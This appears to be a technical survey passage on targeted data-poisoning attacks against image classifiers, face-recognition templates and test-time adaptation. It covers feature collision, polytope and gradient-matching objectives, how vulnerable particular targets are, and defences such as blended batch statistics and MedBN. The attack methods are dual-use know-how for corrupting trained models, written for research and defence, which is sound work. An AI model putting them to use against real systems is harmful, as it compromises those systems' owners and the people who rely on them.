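A single poisoned image failed when training could change all the layers of the network. In this test, a small network already trained on CIFAR-10 was trained for ten more passes over the data. Training changed the early layers so that the poisoned frog had the features of a frog again, and the target airplane's features stayed close to those of other airplanes. To prevent this, the attack used up to 70 poisoned images made from different base images, each overlaid with a copy of the target at 20% or 30% opacity. With 50 such images, about 0.1% of the training set, the network labelled a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. For airplanes, the success rate was 53% with random targets and 70%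 with the 50 correctly classified airplanes about which the network was least confident.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose each image has two features. The training set has two dogs, at $(0,2)$ and $(0,-2)$, and two fish, at $(4,2)$ and $(4,-2)$. The last layer separates them with the widest possible margin, so the boundary is the vertical line $x = 2$. The target is a fish at $(3.1,\,0)$, on the correct side of the line.

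The attacker now alters a dog picture until its features are $(3,0)$, and a human reviewer labels it "dog". The line has to put this picture on the same side as the other dogs, and the line with the widest margin is now at 3.5. The classifier therefore labels the target, at 3.1, as "dog".

In two dimensions, the shift also affects every other fish between 2 and 3.5. With thousands of features, the boundary can turn towards the poisoned image while leaving most other images on the same side as before. In the dog and fish experiment, the boundary turned by 23 degrees on average, with hardly any loss of accuracy.

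However, an attack can fail even when the poisoned example is close to the target. If the target were at $(3.6,\,0)$ instead, the poisoned dog would still be its nearest training example, at a distance of 0.6, while the nearest fish would be more than 2 away. But the target would be on the fish side of the line at 3.5, so the attack would fail.

### Surrounding the target

The attacker can do better with two poisoned dogs, at $(3.6,\,1)$ and $(3.6,\,-1)$. Both are further from the target than the one that failed, but the target lies halfway between them, so any straight line with both of them on the dog side has the target on that side too.

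Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, turned this into an attack and proved the general statement behind it. The point $\phi(x^*)$ is a weighted average of a set of points if and only if every linear classifier that gives those points the same label also gives that label to $\phi(x^*)$. The set of all such averages is a convex polytope, so the attack is called the convex polytope attack. The guarantee holds for any last layer that fits the poisoned images, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the owner will train.

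The attacker may not know the feature layers either. Zhu and colleagues therefore craft the poisoned images $x_1,\dots,x_k$ on $m$ substitute networks at once, with feature maps $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m$:

$$\min_{c,\,x}\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|\phi_i(x^*)-\sum_{j}c_{ij}\,\phi_i(x_j)\big\|^2}{\|\phi_i(x^*)\|^2},\qquad c_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j c_{ij}=1$$

No pixel may differ from its value in the base image by more than a set limit. The weights $c_{ij}$ can differ from one network to the next, so the target only has to lie somewhere inside the polytope in each network. This is less strict than requiring a collision, and it leaves fewer visible traces. When feature collision was used to disguise a fish among pictures of hooks, the outline of the fish became visible in the hooks.

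The victim network had already trained on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images, and its owner fine-tuned it on 500 more, five of which were poisoned ships. The 50 targets were frogs. With frozen feature layers, the polytope attack succeeded about half the time or more on most networks, including some whose design none of the substitutes shared. Feature collision never reached a 50% success rate. When the owner fine-tuned every layer, the polytope attack almost always failed until Zhu and colleagues applied its objective to several layers at once. It then succeeded more than 60% of the time on networks whose design was among the substitutes, but still transferred poorly to GoogLeNet, whose design differed more.

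The optimisation stops as soon as the target is inside the polytope, which often leaves it near the edge, where a small difference between networks puts it outside again. In *Bullseye Polytope*, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) fix all the weights at $1/k$, so that the average of the poisoned images' features lands on the target. They report an average gain in success rate of 7.44% with frozen feature layers and 26.75% with full fine-tuning. The attack is also much faster because it skips the search for weights, which took most of the 17 hours the older method needed to craft five images.

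### Matching gradients

All of these attacks start from a network that is already trained. If the owner trains from scratch, there are no fixed features to collide with. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, work with the gradient instead, since that is what changes the weights whatever the features are. If the attacker could insert the target with the wrong label $y'$, each training step would follow the gradient of the loss on $(x^*,y')$. The attacker cannot do this, but can alter correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient points the same way. With alterations $\Delta_i$ to images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the attacker minimises

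$$1-\cos\Big(\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x^*,y'),\ \sum_i\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_i+\Delta_i,\,y_i)\Big)$$

where $\theta$ are the weights of one clean, trained network and the cosine measures how closely two directions agree. By the one-step relation from the section on updates, a small step that fits the poisoned images then also makes the network more inclined to give the target the label $y'$.

Geiping and colleagues prove that if the full training gradient stays aligned with the gradient of the attacker's loss throughout training, and the steps are small enough, training converges to a point where the attacker's gradient is zero. The attacker optimises the alignment for only one set of weights, so it may not last as the weights change. In the training run they measured, the alignment stayed positive throughout with the poisoned data, but without the poisoned data it turned negative after an early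 phase.

On CIFAR-10, they altered 1% of the training images, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on the 0–255 scale. They drew ten random targets and trained eight new networks from scratch on each poisoned dataset. With gradient matching, a ResNet-18 gave the target the chosen label 90% of the time. In the same set-up, the feature collision objective succeeded 1.25% of the time and the bullseye polytope objective 3.75%. On a much shallower network with a looser pixel limit, these older objectives reached 52.5% and 78.75%, and gradient matching reached 86.25%.

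The attack also worked on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. With 0.05% of the images poisoned and a pixel limit of 8, it succeeded 80% of the time, which presumably means eight of ten targets, since the researchers trained one network for each. They also poisoned ImageNet for a single target, with a pixel limit of 32, and uploaded it to Google's Cloud AutoML, whose models they could not inspect. The chosen label ranked first in one of five runs and in the top five in all of them.

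These percentages understate the scale of the attack, because all the poisoned images come from the class to which the attacker wants the model to assign the target. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so 1% of the dataset is a tenth of that class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 0.1% of the dataset, the share poisoned in several of the experiments, is as many images as an average class contains. In one experiment, which aimed to have an otter classified as a Labrador retriever, the attacker must have altered nearly every Labrador image in the dataset.

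### What later tests found

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found that the success of poisoning attacks is highly sensitive to the test set-up, and proposed a common benchmark. In its CIFAR-10 test, the victim trains from scratch with 1% of the images poisoned and each pixel changed by at most 8. The attacker crafts the poison on a ResNet-18, and the results for the other two networks show how well it transfers to a different design. The figures below are success rates, most of them over 100 trials. The last row is a newer attack by Chen and colleagues.

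| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Convex polytope | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Bullseye polytope | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Gradient matching | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Chen and colleagues | 52% | 42% | 20% |

Lowering the pixel limit from 16 to 8 is probably the main reason gradient matching drops from 90% to 45%. The attack also loses most of its effectiveness on VGG11, but an attacker who doesn't know the design can craft the poison on several. When Geiping and colleagues used two networks of each of the three designs, VGG11 assigned the target the chosen label in 35% of trials. The ranking also varies by dataset. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, Aghakhani and colleagues cite benchmark results in which the bullseye polytope came first, with 44%.

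The owner's training recipe matters about as much as the design of the network. Many owners randomly shift and flip their training images (data augmentation). When Geiping and colleagues crafted poison without allowing for augmentation, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to 32.5% if the owner used it. Simulating augmentation during crafting brought the rate back up to 91.25%. Allowing for augmentation that the owner does not use can also make the attack less successful. In a test by Chen and colleagues, this mismatch cut the success rate of gradient matching from 82% to 12%.

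### When the attacker has only similar pictures

In most of these tests, the attacker has the exact target image, but an attacker targeting the stop sign mentioned earlier would not. Aghakhani and colleagues crafted poison from several pictures of one object. With a frozen feature extractor, the model mislabelled 49.56% of new pictures of that object, over 16% more than when they crafted the poison from a single picture.

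Chen and colleagues trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned. In one experiment, the target was a particular car photographed from many viewpoints. In another, it was a bird species, so the attack had to work on individual birds the attacker had never seen. Chen and colleagues noticed that matching only the direction of the gradient generalised poorly in some networks, so they multiplied the objective of Geiping and colleagues by the squared distance between the two gradients to account for their size too.

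| Target and network | Direction only | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|
| Car, ResNet-18 | 82.4% | 90.1% |
| Car, small network | 30.4% | 76.5% |
| Bird species, ResNet-18 | 59.9% | 71.2% |
| Bird species, small network | 14.5% | 50.7% |

With the new objective, the poisoned network's overall accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of a clean network's. An attacker doesn't need the exact target, but the attack fails more often as the target varies more.

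### Why an average success rate misleads

Nearly all the figures so far are averages over random targets. An attacker like the bidding firm has one target and cannot exchange it for an easier one, so the average is a poor guide to its chances. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured how much success varies between targets. They ran gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 airplanes, once for each of the nine wrong labels, and trained eight networks from scratch each time, with 1% of the data poisoned. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded in all eight networks, and 17.44% succeeded in fewer than 40% of them.

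They then looked for measurements on clean models that predict how hard a target is to poison. The simplest is ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA). The defender trains $M$ networks from different random weights for $N$ passes over clean data, and records how often they classify the target correctly along the way:

$$\text{EPA}=\frac{\text{number of correct answers for } x^*}{M\times N}$$

Each network classifies the target once after every pass, so an EPA of 1 means that no network ever misclassified it. For CIFAR-10, $M$ was 100 and $N$ was 40. The idea is that an image whose predicted label keeps changing during clean training lies near a decision boundary, where a little poison can change how it is classified. Among airplanes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 images with the highest EPA and 93.83% on the 50 with the lowest.

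Part of this gap could be an artefact, because clean networks often misclassify low-EPA images anyway. One car had an EPA of 0.0275, so the networks almost never recognised it even without an attack. But a smaller test shows that this isn't the whole explanation. For attacks that turn airplanes into birds, Xu and colleagues compared high-EPA images with lower-EPA ones that the finished clean network labelled correctly with over 98% confidence. The attack succeeded on 46.8% of the high-EPA images and 90.5% of the lower-EPA ones. The final confidence was nearly the same for both groups, so a defender who checks only the finished model would miss the difference in vulnerability.

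Adding more poison helps only a little against difficult targets. In a test with ten images of each kind, raising the poisoned share from 1% to 5% increased the success rate on high-EPA targets only from 64% to 73%. Attacks on low-EPA targets succeeded 70% of the time with a poisoned share of just 0.1%.

EPA requires the correct label, which nobody has yet for a new item. Xu and colleagues therefore also propose the dominant prediction score, the share of predictions that went to the most common label, whichever it was. Two further measurements take account of the wrong label $y'$ that the attacker wants. The poisoning distance is the smallest single gradient step on the mislabelled target that changes its prediction:

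$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0:\ f(x^*;\,w-\eta\, g)=y'\},\qquad g=\nabla_w\,\ell(x^*,y';\,w)$$

The last measurement, $\tau$, is a lower bound on the share of poisoned data needed to make training settle at the weights this step leads to. Other weights also misclassify the target, so a smaller attack may still succeed. For each of the ten classes, Xu and colleagues compared the easiest and hardest wrong labels to induce. On average, $\delta$ and $\tau$ each ranked the two correctly in eight classes, and both were wrong for horses.

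The measurements separate extreme targets better than they rank ordinary ones. Across 200 random targets from one class, the correlation between EPA and the success of gradient matching was −0.144, so EPA accounted for about 2% of the variation. For the bullseye polytope, the correlation was −0.511. On TinyImageNet, EPA failed altogether to predict success, and in one comparison gradient matching succeeded more often on high-EPA targets (66%) than on low-EPA ones (25%). Xu and colleagues attribute this to the networks having learned the task poorly from only 500 images per class.

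They suggest that defenders identify the most vulnerable items in advance and protect them with manual inspection, certified defences, or a check on whether several models agree. They did not test this. Protecting only those items would leave many others exposed, since poisoning succeeded nearly half the time even against the airplane images that were hardest to attack. The defender would also need to have the items in advance, and a spam filter's owner does not have next week's mail. The owner could keep older versions of the filter and use them to calculate each new message's dominant prediction score, which needs no label, but those versions would have to predate the attack.

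### From one training run to an online learner

An online learner that fine-tunes on each week's new data repeats the kind of training that Zhu and colleagues attacked, and many attackers could insert five poisoned images among 500. The ten extra passes in the experiment by Shafahi and colleagues also resemble a scheduled update of a network already in use. In their transfer-learning test, the boundary rotated mostly during the first pass over the data, so even a short update might be enough for the attack to work.

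The attacker will rarely know the current weights, but this seems to matter less than one might expect. Gradient matching reached 90% on networks with new random weights the attacker had never seen. A different network design or an unexpected training recipe weakened the attack more. However, the networks with new weights trained on the same data the attacker used, whereas an online learner's data change over time. Zhu and colleagues found that their poison still transferred when the substitutes and the victim shared no training images, although the feature layers were frozen in that test.

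Poisoning a network by adding examples is probably harder than these experiments suggest. Shafahi and colleagues added their poisoned image to the dog and fish data, but Geiping, Chen and Xu and their colleagues altered images that were already in the training set. Xu and colleagues consider replacement notably easier, and the class sizes indicate why. An attacker who overwrites every Labrador retriever image leaves no clean ones to counteract the poison, while one who can only add images leaves them all in place.

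In all of these experiments, the researchers trained each victim model once and then classified the target, with no further training after the attack. The studies in earlier sections that did keep updating a neural network, by Pang and colleagues and by Hu and Duan, measured overall accuracy. To find out how long a clean-label attack on one item lasts, an experimenter would have to poison one update, continue training on honest data, and test the target after every further update.

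The mechanisms suggest that how long the poisoning lasts depends on which layers the owner retrains. If the feature layers stay frozen and the owner refits only the last layer to a sliding window, the line in the two-dimensional example stays at 3.5 while the poisoned dog is in the window. It returns to 2 when the dog leaves, provided the other examples stay the same. If the feature layers also learn, each update could separate the poisoned images from the target, as training did when Shafahi and colleagues used a single poisoned image. Later honest data may also overwrite the change, as in the linear models.

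The attack also depends on where the learner gets its labels. Feature collision needs an independent labeller to label the poisoned image "dog". Some online learners avoid this work by labelling new data with their own current predictions. In the example, the current model has its line at 2 and would label the poisoned image, at 3, as a fish. Refitting with that label moves the line to 1.5, which puts the target further inside the correct class.

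## Models that update on unlabelled inputs

When a model labels its own training data, the attacker cannot choose the labels. This protected the target in the last example, because the model labelled the poisoned image as a fish. But an attacker who can predict the model's labels can submit only inputs whose labels help the attack. Attackers can also add training data more easily, since a poisoned photograph on the web has to be collected into a dataset and get past a labeller, while a self-updating model trains on the inputs people submit to it.

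Researchers have studied poisoning through unlabelled inputs mainly in face recognition systems that update their stored record of the user and in image classifiers that adapt to each new batch of images.

### Face templates that follow the user

A face recognition system stores a template of the user's face and accepts anyone who looks similar enough to it. Faces change with age, and pictures change with the light and the camera angle, so many systems update the template with images from successful logins. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) gives Apple's Face ID as an example. Face ID can add a new image after it accepts a face, and also after it rejects one if the user then promptly enters the correct passcode.

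The attacker wants the system to accept the attacker's own, unaltered face as the victim's. That face differs too much from the template, so the attacker first submits a series of intermediate faces. Each is close enough to the current template for the system to accept it and learn from it, which moves the template a little towards the attacker's face. This is an attack on an online learner with a single target, although the target is a person, whose image differs slightly at every login.

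Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems* (2012), attacked a simple face recognition system whose template is the average of ten enrolled images. Its login threshold accepts about 1% of impostors, and its threshold for updating the template is stricter. They adapted the attack that Kloft and Laskov had analysed for anomaly detectors, placing each fake face as far towards the attacker's template as the update threshold allows. The paper's printed bound on the number of fake faces divides by the update threshold instead of by the distance that threshold allows. This must be a slip, because it implies that a stricter threshold makes the attack easier.

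The researchers collected 60 webcam images of each of 40 people and simulated the attack for all 1,560 pairs of attacker and victim. The attacker knew everything about the system, and the victim never logged in during the attack. Most attacks replaced the victim's template completely after 10 to 20 fakes. After only five, the system accepted the attacker's real face 10% to 20% of the time and still recognised the victim about as often as before. After ten, it accepted the attacker nearly half the time for most victims, but it also rejected most victims much more often. If the template averages all past images instead of a fixed number, an attack that would otherwise need 20 fakes needs at least 64.

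The strict update threshold was a poor defence. When nobody attacked the system, no updates took place for most users, so they gained nothing from its ability to adapt. An attacker who knew the threshold could still place each fake just inside it.

Biggio, Didaci and colleagues (2013) report in *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* that the attack also works against systems that store several templates per user or use other matching methods, and in more realistic scenarios.

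Lovisotto and colleagues object that an attacker who can present arbitrary fake faces does not need to poison the system, since a printed photo of the victim would unlock it. They also expect a victim who keeps getting rejected to enrol again, which removes the poison. They therefore assume an attacker with only physical access to the camera and one photo of the victim, who wants the system to accept both the attacker and the victim. The attacker also tries to avoid rejections, because Face ID, for example, asks for the passcode after five failures.

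This attack succeeded against modern face recognition networks in over 70% of cases, with fewer than ten injection attempts, when the attacker knew the network and the update rule. The success rate fell to around 15% when the attacker had to develop the attack on substitute networks. The attacker adds no trigger to their face at the final login, so this is not a backdoor in the sense defined earlier, despite the paper's title.

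Their defence relies on malicious updates repeatedly moving the template in the same direction. Natural changes can do this too, so they tested the detector against several kinds of natural variation. When the detector was set to miss malicious updates at the same rate as it flagged legitimate ones, that rate was between 7% and 14%. Because an attack takes several updates, the detector has more than one chance to catch it, and it caught over 99% of attacks after two injections.

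### How a classifier adapts to a batch

An image classifier trained on clear photographs makes more mistakes on foggy ones. Test-time adaptation adjusts the classifier during use by updating it on each batch of unlabelled images before it classifies them. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes two common ways of doing this, both of which make the prediction for one input depend on the other inputs in its batch.

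The simpler method changes how the network normalises its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each activation and divide by a standard deviation. These statistics conventionally come from the training data, but an adapting model re-estimates them from the current batch, which can cancel much of the shift that fog causes.

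Suppose a batch of 200 contains 190 honest inputs whose activations at some point in the network have mean 0 and variance 1, and 10 injected inputs with an activation of 10. The batch mean is $100/200=0.5$. The average squared activation is $(190+1{,}000)/200=5.95$, so the variance is $5.95-0.25=5.7$ and the standard deviation is about 2.39. A target with an activation of 1 would have kept that value without the attack. Now the layer turns it into

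$$\frac{1-0.5}{2.39}\approx 0.21$$

If the next layer computes the score $2u-1$ from the normalised activation $u$, the score falls from 1 to −0.58. If the sign of the score determines the label, the label flips, even though the target and the network's weights are unchanged.

The other method does change the weights. The entropy of a prediction, $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, is large when the model spreads its probability over several labels. A method called TENT takes a gradient step that lowers the average entropy of the predictions on a batch, which makes the model more confident in the labels it already rates as most likely. Other methods train the model on its own predictions as if they were correct labels.

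For the linear classifier from the section on updates, let $s=w\cdot z$ be the score of an injected input and $p=\sigma(s)$. One step of entropy minimisation on this input changes the target's score by

$$\eta\; s\,p(1-p)\;(z\cdot x^*)$$

Without labels, the sign of the input's score determines the direction of the step, as the label $y$ did in the labelled version. To lower the score of a legitimate item, the attacker needs an input that overlaps with the target but that the model already classifies as spam. In the worked example, with weights $(0.5,\,0.3)$, target $(1,\,1)$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the most effective first injection with features between −1 and 1 is about $(-0.8,\,1)$. It lowers the target's score by 0.0005, whereas the labelled injection lowered it by 0.099. Losing control of the label clearly handicaps the attacker, although a neural network gives them many more features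 to work with.

The effects of the two methods also last for different lengths of time. The model re-estimates its normalization statistics for every batch, so through these statistics injected inputs can influence only others in the same batch. Changes to the weights carry over to later batches, as in other online learners.

### The Distribution Invading Attack

In Wu and colleagues' Distribution Invading Attack, the attacker adds malicious images to a batch so that the adapted model gives one benign, unmodified image $x^*$ a chosen wrong label $y'$. In the main experiments, the attacker knows the model's current weights and can see the benign inputs in the batch, perhaps with an insider's help.

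Let $X$ be the whole batch, including the malicious images $X_{\text{mal}}$. The model's parameters consist of the normalization statistics $\theta_B(X)$, the weights $\theta_A$ that adaptation changes, and the remaining weights $\theta_F$, which stay fixed. The attacker solves

$$\min_{X_{\text{mal}}}\ \ell\big(f(x^*;\ \theta_A^*,\theta_B(X),\theta_F),\ y'\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \theta_A^*=\arg\min_{\theta_A} L_{\text{adapt}}\big(X;\ \theta_A,\theta_B(X),\theta_F\big)$$

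The inner problem is the adaptation, for example entropy minimisation. The outer problem is to find images that make the adapted model assign the label $y'$ to the target. This search is slow because each attempt requires solving the inner problem again.

Wu and colleagues avoid this with an approximation. Adaptation usually takes a single short gradient step per batch, so they treat $\theta_A$ as unchanged and drop the inner problem. The malicious images then affect the target only through the batch statistics, which are simple functions of the images, so the attacker can repeatedly adjust the pixels to lower the loss. The approximate attack worked about as well as the full version or better, and the attacker does not need to know which adaptation method the owner uses.

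The attack was tested on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, versions of standard image collections with added noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions. In each batch of 200 images, the attack aimed to make the model give one randomly chosen image a randomly chosen wrong label. The malicious images could have any valid pixel values. The table gives success rates for a model that only re-estimates its statistics, and for the most resistant of five methods that also update weights.

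| Dataset | Malicious images in the batch | Statistics only | Most resistant of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 (5%) | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20 (10%) | 55.5% | 45.7% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 (20%) | 92.8% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10 (5%) | 46.8% | 26.1% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20 (10%) | 93.7% | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 (20%) | 100% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet-C | 5 (2.5%) | 80.8% | 57.9% |
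| ImageNet-C | 10 (5%) | 99.5% | 92.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 20 (10%) | 100% | 100% |

The two CIFAR tests used the same network design, yet the attack did much better on CIFAR-100-C. One likely reason is that the model's predictions are less confident there. Without an attack, it misclassified 34.5% of CIFAR-100-C images and 10.7% of CIFAR-10-C images. The network's design also affects the attack's success. On CIFAR-10-C with 40 malicious images, the attack succeeded 92.8% of the time against a network with 28 normalization layers and 79.1% of the time against one with 16.

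An attack with 40 malicious images can also cause errors on other images in the batch. To limit this, Wu and colleagues added a term that penalises errors on the other honest images. On CIFAR-10-C, this kept the loss of accuracy to about two percentage points, and the attack still succeeded more than 75% of the time. They also made the malicious images less conspicuous by letting each pixel differ from an ordinary picture by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale. With 32 of these images, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time on ImageNet-C.

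The target has to be in the same batch as the malicious images. An attacker who does not know which batch that will be must spread malicious images across the whole stream. With 100 batches of 200 inputs, for example, averaging ten malicious images per batch takes 1,000 images instead of ten. Wu and colleagues simulated an attacker in this position who also had no access to the benign inputs. This attacker crafted the malicious images using training images with similar noise as substitutes, although elsewhere Wu and colleagues assume the attacker has no access to the training data.

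| Attacker, with an average of 5 or 10 malicious images per batch | Statistics only | TENT |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the honest inputs and knows the batch | 92% / 100% | 92% / 100% |
| Sees no honest inputs | 64% / 100% | 52% / 92% |
| Sees no honest inputs and does not know the batch | 60% / 100% | 44% / 92% |

These tests covered only one ImageNet-C corruption. All the reported rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 trials per setting, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The results still indicate that ten malicious images can make up for what the attacker cannot see.

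### How realistic the assumptions are

Two later papers argue that the original attack assumes too much, but they object to different assumptions.

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, consider an attacker who is one of many users of a cloud service. The attacker cannot see other users' inputs or the weights as they change, but can know the original weights if the service started from a public model. The attacker also cannot take over the whole input stream or submit all the poison before the service opens, and every query counts towards the attack budget.

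In the attack by Su and colleagues, the attacker trains a copy of the service's model on the service's answers to the attacker's own queries, and crafts the poison on this copy. The poisoned images have features similar to those of ordinary images, so that their effect carries over to benign inputs. Su and colleagues tried two objectives. One makes the model spread its probability over all the wrong labels, which causes large updates under entropy minimisation. The other makes the model confident in a wrong label, and varies that label so that no class dominates.

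They measured the error rate on honest users' inputs. On CIFAR-10-C, with the poison spread evenly through the stream, the results included:

| Adaptation method | No attack | 2023 attack under the new rules | Stronger of their own two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 26.0% | 73.9% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 45.2% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 19.5% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 18.1% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 19.1% |

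Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation methods are more robust than researchers had believed. This is true under the older attack, and for CoTTA and ROID it is true even under the new attacks. An unadapted model misclassified 43.8% of these images, so owners using the last three methods in the table would do better on average to keep adapting, even under attack. However, the new attack raised TENT's error rate far above the unadapted model's.

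Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, object to the 2023 attack's use of correct labels. Nobody has labelled the inputs, so even an insider who can see every input in a batch would know only the model's predictions. When the researchers replaced the correct labels with predicted ones, the attack almost stopped working. With 40 malicious images in a batch of 200 from CIFAR-10-C, the error rate of a model that re-estimates its statistics rose from 20.0% to only 21.0%, compared with 34.1% when the attacker had the correct labels.

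They then built an attack that needs no labels. It moves the features of benign images away from the average for their predicted class, closer to the average of the whole batch, and away from where they were before the update. This raised the error rate on CIFAR-10-C to 38.9%, more than the original attack did with labels. On CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, the two attacks were about equally effective. When the attacker knew only the original weights, the error rate on CIFAR-10-C was still 36.0%.

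| Assumption | Wu and colleagues | Su and colleagues | Rifat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights the attacker knows | Current | Original | Current in the main tests, original in others |
| Honest inputs in the batch | Visible in most tests | Hidden | Visible |
| Correct labels of honest inputs | Needed only to raise or limit errors on them | Not needed | Not needed |
| Aim in the main tests | One wrong prediction | More errors overall | More errors overall |

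The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Rifat and colleagues assume that the attacker can see other users' inputs, which Su and colleagues consider unrealistic. The experiments may also test different parts of the adaptation. Rifat and colleagues put malicious and honest inputs in the same batch, so the attack can work through the batch statistics. All five adaptation methods they tested had similar error rates on CIFAR-10-C, between 37% and 40%. Su and colleagues define a batch as a mixture of both kinds of input, but an appendix to their paper describes whole poisoned minibatches arriving at intervals. If honest inputs arrive in other batches, the poison can affect them only through the weights that carry over, and the methods differ much more in how they update those weights. This would explain why SAR's error rate reached 37.3% in Rifat and colleagues' experiments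 and 26.8% in Su and colleagues', although the networks and the amounts of poison may also have differed.

The objection about labels is weak for a single target. The targeted version of the 2023 attack uses the target image and the attacker's chosen wrong label, and it needs correct labels only for the added term that protects accuracy on other images. The objection about seeing honest inputs does apply, but neither of the later papers measured success on a chosen item, so the main evidence on this objection is the small test by Wu and colleagues. Knowing the current weights seems to matter less, since Su and colleagues' attack on TENT caused almost the same error rate with the trained copy (73.9%) as with the real weights (73.6%).

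### Targets that carry a trigger

*Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, May 2026) describes an attack on selected inputs. The attacker knows only the original model and cannot see other users' inputs, as in Su and colleagues' setting. To prepare the malicious images, the attacker repeatedly simulates a batch using their own pictures, some of which stand in for victims and others for honest inputs. The attack worked in 79% to 96% of cases on CIFAR-10-C, depending on the adaptation method and the trigger, and in 88% to 97% on ImageNet-C.

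But the model misclassifies only inputs that carry the attacker's trigger, such as a small patch or a wave pattern. The attacker may put the trigger on a physical object that somebody else later photographs, and so never handle the victim's file. This attack is still a backdoor, so it would not help the bidding firm.

The 2023 attack can target a single image. Its targeted objective contains only that image, which the experiments picked at random in each trial along with its wrong label, and one version explicitly protects accuracy on the rest of the batch. Nguyen and Nguyen nevertheless classify it as "Global/class-wise", meaning that it affects all inputs or a whole class, and present their own 2026 attack as more selective than all earlier ones. They also list the attack by Rifat and colleagues as needing no access to user data, although it computes its loss on the honest inputs in the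 batch. The 2026 attack is new in that a trigger selects the victims, so the attacker doesn't need their images in advance.

Their experiments do show that keeping other predictions normal can be hard. In 99.9% of the optimisation steps they measured, the change that most helped the attack conflicted with the change that best preserved predictions on other inputs. Giving both aims equal priority cut the attack's success rate in one comparison from 87% to 38%. Their method, which puts the attack first, reached 91%. An attack on one untriggered image changes fewer predictions, so the conflict may be milder in that case, but they did not test this.

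### Defences for models that adapt

Batch statistics are the easiest part to protect, because the model still has the statistics from its training data, which malicious inputs cannot change. Wu and colleagues blend the two sets:

$$\bar\mu=\tau\mu_{\text{train}}+(1-\tau)\mu_{\text{batch}},\qquad \bar\sigma^2=\tau\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+(1-\tau)\sigma^2_{\text{batch}}$$

With $\tau=1$ the model uses only the training statistics. The paper's prose reverses the two ends of this range, but the formula and the appendix agree. Suppose the training mean in the worked example was 0 and the variance 1. With $\tau=0.6$, the blended mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation about 1.70, so the target's activation becomes 0.47. The score is −0.06, so the label still flips, but barely. With $\tau=0.8$ the score is about 0.29 and the attack fails. However, a larger $\tau$ leaves the model less able to adapt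 to fog.

On ImageNet-C, accuracy fell only when $\tau$ exceeded 0.6. At that value, the attack's success rate with 20 malicious images fell to about 20% for models trained on deliberately misleading inputs (adversarial training). Adversarial training alone reduced the success rate by about 80% against 8 malicious images, but 32 images brought it back above 70%. Wu and colleagues also found that the attack mainly changes the statistics in the later layers, so they used only training statistics there. Combined with blending, this cut the success rate by about 50% for a standard model, with negligible loss of accuracy. They warn that an attacker with more malicious images may still succeed.

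Rifat and colleagues are less optimistic. They found that the best value of $\tau$ depends on the adaptation method. For the model that only re-estimates statistics, setting $\tau$ to 0.8 lowered the error rate under their attack from 38.9% to 34.2%, still far above the 20.0% without an attack.

Another defence, MedBN, uses the median of the batch instead of the mean. In the worked example, if the honest activations follow a bell curve, the ten injected inputs move the median to only about 0.07, compared with 0.5 for the mean. Forty injected inputs move the median to about 0.3, and a network has many such layers, so MedBN reduces the shift but doesn't remove it. An attacker may find a median hard to optimise against, because changing one activation usually doesn't move it. Rifat and colleagues avoided this problem by crafting the malicious images on a model with ordinary normalisation, and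 MedBN was largely ineffective against those images. Nguyen and Nguyen used the same approach, and their attack still succeeded about 80% of the time.

Su and colleagues started from simple entropy minimisation on CIFAR-10-C and added defences one at a time to protect the weights. The columns give error rates under two attacks, one that spreads probability over the wrong labels and one that makes the model confident in a wrong label.

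| Defences in use | Spread-out attack | Confident attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| Ignore inputs with high entropy | 35.9% | 46.2% |
| Also require consistent predictions on altered copies of each input | 20.1% | 24.0% |
| Also average the weights over many updates | 19.8% | 20.2% |

With all three defences, the error rate is close to the 19.7% that TENT had without an attack. But the attacks in this test were not designed to overcome this combination. The entropy filter looks especially easy to evade, because both Rifat and colleagues and Nguyen and Nguyen produced malicious inputs with entropy as low as that of honest ones. CoTTA, which averages the weights, did better at first. It cut the success of the trigger attack to about 13%, but blurring, cropping and flipping the malicious images brought it back to about 41%.

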